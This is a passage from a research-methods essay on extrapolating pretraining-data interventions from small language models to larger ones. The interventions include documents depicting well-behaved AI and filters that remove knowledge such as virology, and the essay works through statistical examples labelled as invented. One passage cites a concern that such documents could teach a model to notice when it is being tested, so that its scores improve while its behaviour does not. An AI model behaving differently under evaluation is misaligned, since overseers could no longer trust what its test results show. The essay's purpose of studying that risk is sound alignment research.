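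The experiments with invented charters give this view some support. Baines and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter model and found that midtraining did not affect its behaviour at any dose, although the largest was only 50 million tokens. The 110-billion-parameter model improved more on undemonstrated rules than the 27-billion-parameter one. But the two models come from different developers, and contradictory examples easily changed the behaviour of both.

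The opposite expectation is that simple stories will not change how a larger model behaves on real tasks. The model may recognise them as a genre of machine-written text about AI safety and draw on them only to answer questions in the same genre. None of the four teams argues for this outright. OpenAI comes closest, warning that such documents could make a model better at noticing that it is being tested, which would improve its scores without changing how it behaves at other times. The results in the o4-mini-sized model fit this expectation, but they fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that reasoning training outweighed a modest amount of text added late in training.

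Testing Tice's failed stories on a larger model with the same post-training could help decide between the two views. If the stories worked better, that would support the view that larger models infer more. If the larger model improved only on questions that read like its training documents, that would support the other view. The answer may also depend on the kind of text. A model might learn to discount stories about other AI systems but still learn from comments in its own assistant's voice.

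None of the four studies trained a GPT-2-sized model. The smallest model they trained from scratch has 1.7 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest GPT-2, and without the added comments it scored at chance on the constitution questions. GPT-2 small would probably do no better, so the lack of an effect on unfamiliar dilemmas would be almost no evidence about a larger model. An improvement on questions that closely resemble the added documents would be more informative, since that effect had the same direction in Tice's models and OpenAI's. But OpenAI's larger model also improved on such questions and still did not behave consistently better in conversations or as an agent.

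## How should a team decide whether to run the larger experiment?

A larger experiment is worth running if the chance of finding a useful effect, multiplied by the effect's value, exceeds the experiment's cost. A team can estimate that chance by measuring the effect at several small model sizes and extending the trend to the target size.

### The difference between arms as a line

A team should track the difference in score between the two arms at each model size. Both arms usually improve as models grow, and subtracting one score from the other largely cancels errors in the assumed shape of that improvement.

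Extrapolating each arm separately is riskier. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to independent samples of runs with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes, varied widely. Far beyond the data, the predicted difference between two arms depends mostly on those estimates. When Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, the fits predicted that one would eventually overtake the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared one.

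The simplest trend for the difference is a straight line in the logarithm of model size:

$$\text{effect}(N) = a + b\,\log_{10} N$$

Here b is the change in the effect for each tenfold increase in parameters. Every doubling of size covers the same distance on a logarithmic scale. A team can estimate the slope better from a few widely spaced sizes than from many close together. The ratio of training tokens to parameters should stay the same across sizes, or the slope will reflect changes in that ratio as well as in size.

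### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a filter changes the score on the removed subject by −4 points at 124 million parameters, −6 at 355 million and −7 at 774 million. Each figure has a standard error of 1.6 points, about what three seeds per arm gave in the earlier example. (All these numbers are invented.)

The average effect is −5.7 points, and the least-squares slope is −3.8 points per tenfold increase in size. A target of 6.9 billion parameters lies 1.33 tenfold steps beyond the middle of the data, so the line predicts about −10.7. With K sizes, u for the logarithm of size, ū for its average and u* for the target, the standard error of the prediction is

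$$SE_{\text{pred}} = 1.6\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{(u^{*}-\bar u)^2}{\sum_j (u_j-\bar u)^2}} \approx 3.9$$

The 95% interval runs from about −18 to −3. It excludes zero, so the small runs support the direction of the effect. They don't settle its size, because a fall of 3 points might be useless and one of 18 would be dramatic. (The interval treats the 1.6 as known. If the team estimated it from these same runs, the interval widens to about −19 to −2.)

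The runs don't show that the effect grows. The 95% interval for the slope, −9.4 to +1.7, includes zero, and a constant effect of −5.7 fits the three results acceptably.

The interval also assumes that the trend stays straight. A gentle curve through the same three points predicts −7.6 instead of −10.7, and three sizes are too few to tell whether the curvature is real or noise. An effect can depart from a straight line because a score reaches chance or because an ability appears only above some size. For Glarou and Jaggi's document filter, a line through the three smaller sizes predicts a rise in medical loss of 1.32 at 1 billion parameters, and the measured rise was 1.27. But a line through smaller models would not have predicted the effect of Minder's comments on risky choices, which jumped from 2 points to 18 between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters.

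### Narrowing the interval

The prediction is a weighted sum of the three measurements, with weights of −1.4, 0.5 and 1.9 from the smallest size to the largest. Lourie and colleagues call each weight the measurement's "leverage". An error of 1 point at 774 million parameters moves the prediction by 1.9 points, compared with half a point for the same error at 355 million. Extra runs therefore improve the prediction most at the smallest and largest sizes, and runs at the smallest size take very little compute.

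The next table compares ways to narrow the interval. It assumes 20 tokens per parameter in the small runs, 500 billion tokens in each large run, and a result at 1.5 billion parameters that falls on the line.

| Design | Compute, as a share of one pair at 6.9B | 95% interval at 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Three sizes, three seeds per arm | 1.3% | −18.3 to −3.1 |
| The same, with ten seeds per arm at 124M only | 1.4% | −17.4 to −4.1 |
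| Three sizes, ten seeds per arm | 4.3% | −14.9 to −6.6 |
| Four sizes (1.5B added), three seeds per arm | 5.2% | −15.5 to −5.9 |
| Four sizes, ten seeds per arm | 17% | −13.3 to −8.1 |

Running ten seeds at three sizes gives a slightly narrower interval than adding a fourth size, and it takes less compute. But a fourth size also tests whether the line is straight. If the effect at 1.5 billion parameters were −4 instead of the predicted −8.2, the team would have good reason to doubt the extrapolation, however narrow its interval.

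### The best of many candidates

Teams often test many candidates and continue with the one that scores best, but choosing it this way tends to exaggerate its effect. Suppose a team tests twenty datasets, each against its own untreated runs, and each measured difference has a standard error of 1.6 points. If none of the datasets has any effect, the best will still show a gain of about 3 points on average.

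If the true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation τ, the winner's expected true effect is

$$\text{true effect} \approx \text{measured effect}\times\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE^2}$$

With τ equal to 1 point, the winner would show a gain of about 3.5 points but have a true effect of about 1. The other 2.5 points would be luck, and extrapolation would increase the error. If the team picked the winner by its result at 774 million parameters, that luck would add almost 5 points to the forecast at 6.9 billion.

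The team can correct for this by retraining the winner with new seeds and estimating the effect from the new runs alone. The untreated arm needs new seeds too, particularly if all the candidates shared it, because an unusually bad result in the untreated arm makes every candidate look good.

It can also be worth testing more than one candidate at the next stage. Wang and colleagues measure "top-k decision regret", or how much worse the best of the k chosen recipes performs in the target model than the best recipe overall. Testing three candidates instead of one triples the compute needed for the next stage, but the team no longer depends on the small models to rank recipes that perform almost equally well.

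### False alarms and missed effects

With a stricter threshold, a team sends fewer useless changes to the next stage (false alarms) but discards more useful ones (missed effects). The right threshold depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

Suppose ten of 100 candidates each add 4.5 points and the rest have no effect. The team trains three seeds per arm, with the same noise as before.

| Gap needed to go forward | Real effects found | Real effects missed | False alarms |
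|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points (5% significance level) | About 5 | About 5 | About 2 |
| 2.5 points (20% significance level) | About 9 | About 1 | About 9 |

If the next stage runs ten fresh seeds per arm on GPT-2 small, each candidate costs about $100. The looser threshold results in seven more false alarms, which cost $700, but keeps four useful changes that would otherwise be lost, so it is worthwhile for most teams. A false alarm that leads to training a pair of 6.9-billion-parameter models costs about $100,000, so the last threshold before that step should be much stricter.

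For the large step, let p be the chance that a useful effect exists at the target size, q the chance that the larger experiment would detect it, B the benefit of finding it and C the cost of the experiment. Running it makes sense if

$$p\,q\,B > C$$

If C is $100,000, B is $500,000 and q is 0.8, the break-even value of p is 25%. If a fall of at least 5 points would be useful, p is about 93% based on the fitted line in the worked example. A cautious team might assume that the straight line has only a 50% chance of being right, and that there would be no useful effect if it is wrong. p would then be about 46%, which is still high enough to go ahead.

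More seeds could raise that figure to at most 50%, because most of the uncertainty is about the line's shape. If the team wants more evidence before spending $100,000, it should add the fourth size.

False alarms matter more when no larger control run will follow. If a small test wrongly suggests that a filter works, a developer who puts it straight into the final model may believe that dangerous knowledge is gone when it isn't. In a test for side effects, missing real harm is the worse mistake, so a team checking whether a filter damages general capability should investigate small drops even if they aren't statistically significant.

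### A null result near chance

A null result is evidence against an intervention only if the test would probably have shown an effect. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that added documents will help the target model. If the small model scores well above chance, a null result might have a 20% probability if the documents work and a 95% probability if they don't. After a null result, the team should then lower its estimate to about 8%. If both arms score at chance, a null result is about equally likely whether or not the documents work, so the estimate should stay at 30%.

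Large models can also score at chance. Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) report in *Does your data spark joy?* that their 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on MMLU, a four-option exam where chance is 25%, after training on 500 billion tokens, and that a model trained on 1 trillion tokens of the same mix scored 35.7%. Comparing two corpora by MMLU accuracy at 500 billion tokens would have shown almost nothing.

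A team in this position should try the continuous measures and larger doses described earlier before dropping the intervention or moving to a larger model.

### Adding the data late in a larger model's training

Instead of training two large models in full, a team can take a partly trained large model and change its data only for the final stretch, which takes less compute. The team trains two copies from the same checkpoint for the same number of tokens, one with the candidate data and one with ordinary text. During this stretch it usually lowers the learning rate to near zero, a step called annealing, which stabilizes the model and makes its scores easier to compare.

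Blakeney and colleagues at Databricks described this approach in 2024. For the last part of a trillion-token training run, they removed the less filtered web text and gave more weight to code and specialised sources. When the new mix covered the last 20% of training, accuracy rose from 14.7% to 23.0% on the GSM8K maths problems and from 35.7% to 42.6% on MMLU.

They then used the last 10% of training to test one group of datasets:

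| Data in the last 10% of training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 35.7% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| New mix | 43.2% | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| New mix without the maths datasets | 29.7% | 11.4% | 21.2% |

The team concluded that these datasets account for most of the maths ability in both the original model and the improved one. That is plausible for the improved model. It doesn't follow for the original, because that model had trained on maths data for 900 billion tokens before the test began, and nobody trained a model without them. The table appears to contain a single run per row. Reading comprehension fell more than 10 points below the original model's score when the maths datasets were missing, which is surprising enough to justify repeating the run.

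Meta used a similar test the same year. It took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model halfway through its training and annealed it on 40 billion tokens, 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mix. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls this more efficient than running a scaling-law experiment for every small dataset. However, a gain in a small model may not carry over to a larger one. In the same report, annealing on the training problems of GSM8K raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on its validation problems by 24%, but the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

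By late 2025 Ai2 was using the method routinely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes "microanneals", in which a model trains on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, while a control trains on 10 billion tokens of web text. At the rate given earlier for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, such a pair would cost about $2,200. Ai2 considered 25 sources of maths data in more than 80 microanneals. It then combined promising sources in full trial runs of 100 billion tokens to see how they worked together, and post-trained those models to check that the gains remained.

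The control matters here too. Adding multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts raised MMLU from 55.6% to 58.8% but lowered GSM8K from 22.4% to 21.2%, compared with web text alone. Ai2 reports gains for the maths datasets relative to the model before annealing, so those gains include whatever the extra training and the falling learning rate would have achieved with any text.

Late tests also need repeat runs. Ai2 trained its 32-billion-parameter model through this stage twice with different seeds, then averaged the two sets of weights. On one maths test, the averaged model scored about 5 points higher than the first run and about 2 points higher than the second, so the two runs differed by about 3 points. Given that difference, the fall of 1.2 points on GSM8K could easily be noise.

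Leaked test questions are especially risky at this stage because models seem to memorise most strongly near the end of training. Ai2 found whole test sets in some of its candidate data, and scores on several benchmarks dropped when it removed those sets.

### Data present from the start

A late test measures what the data add to a model that has already learned a great deal, and the same data can have a different effect when used from the first step. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) resumed training from checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of a run and gave extra weight to different groups of examples. The most useful group changed as training progressed. Ai2 also found that the balance of web topics it had chosen for the main stage brought no improvement over the natural balance in the late stage.

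A late test can undervalue data. *The Finetuner’s Fallacy* (2026) compared two uses of small specialised datasets on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs. Mixing them in from the start, with repetition, gave better results in the subject than saving them for fine-tuning, and preserved general ability. (Its publisher, DatologyAI, sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result.)

Testing new data only at the end of training can overstate their value, because the model has just read them. Blakeney and colleagues varied the share of training, counted from the end, that used their new mix. GSM8K scores kept improving up to 30%, the largest share they tried, but MMLU scores peaked at 10% and the average across 35 tasks peaked at 20%. They infer that the mix would be a poor choice for the whole run.

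Testing a data change only late in training is a poor way to predict a filter's effect, because filters in the medical experiments had much less effect when they started late. Late tests work better for added data, especially when the developer plans to add it late anyway, as with the documents about well-behaved AI systems.

### Criteria to fix before the first run

A team that chooses its rules after seeing the results can justify almost any decision. This is what a written plan might contain for a virology filter:

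| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Main measure | Accuracy on virology questions, scored by the probability of each answer's text |
| Smallest useful effect at 6.9B | A fall of 5 points |
| Largest acceptable side effect | A fall of 1 point on other biology questions |
| Sizes and seeds | 124M, 355M and 774M, with ten seeds per arm |
| Training settings | Learning rate tuned on the untreated arm, with a check at half and double that rate |
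| Failed runs | Replace any run whose loss spikes and does not recover, in either arm |
| Check for a floor effect | No verdict from any size at which the untreated arm is less than 8 points above chance |
| Choice among candidates | At most five filters, with the winner retrained on new seeds |
| Test held back | A second set of questions by other writers, used once at the end |
| Rule for the larger run | Train the pair at 6.9B if the chance of a useful effect is above 25% |

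The plan should include the number of seeds because it is tempting to stop early. If a team tests for significance halfway through its runs and again at the end, and counts a significant result at either point as a success, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%. More checks raise it further.

The plan should also say what result from the larger run would count as confirmation. Large models' scores are noisy too, which limits how closely any forecast can match them. When Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from smaller ones, the errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's score varied more between late checkpoints. In the worked example, if scores still vary by 2 points from run to run at 6.9 billion parameters, a single pair of runs could show an effect anywhere from −20 to −1 even if the line is right. A measured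 effect of −2 would therefore be consistent with the forecast, but it would fall short of the 5 points the team had decided it needed.
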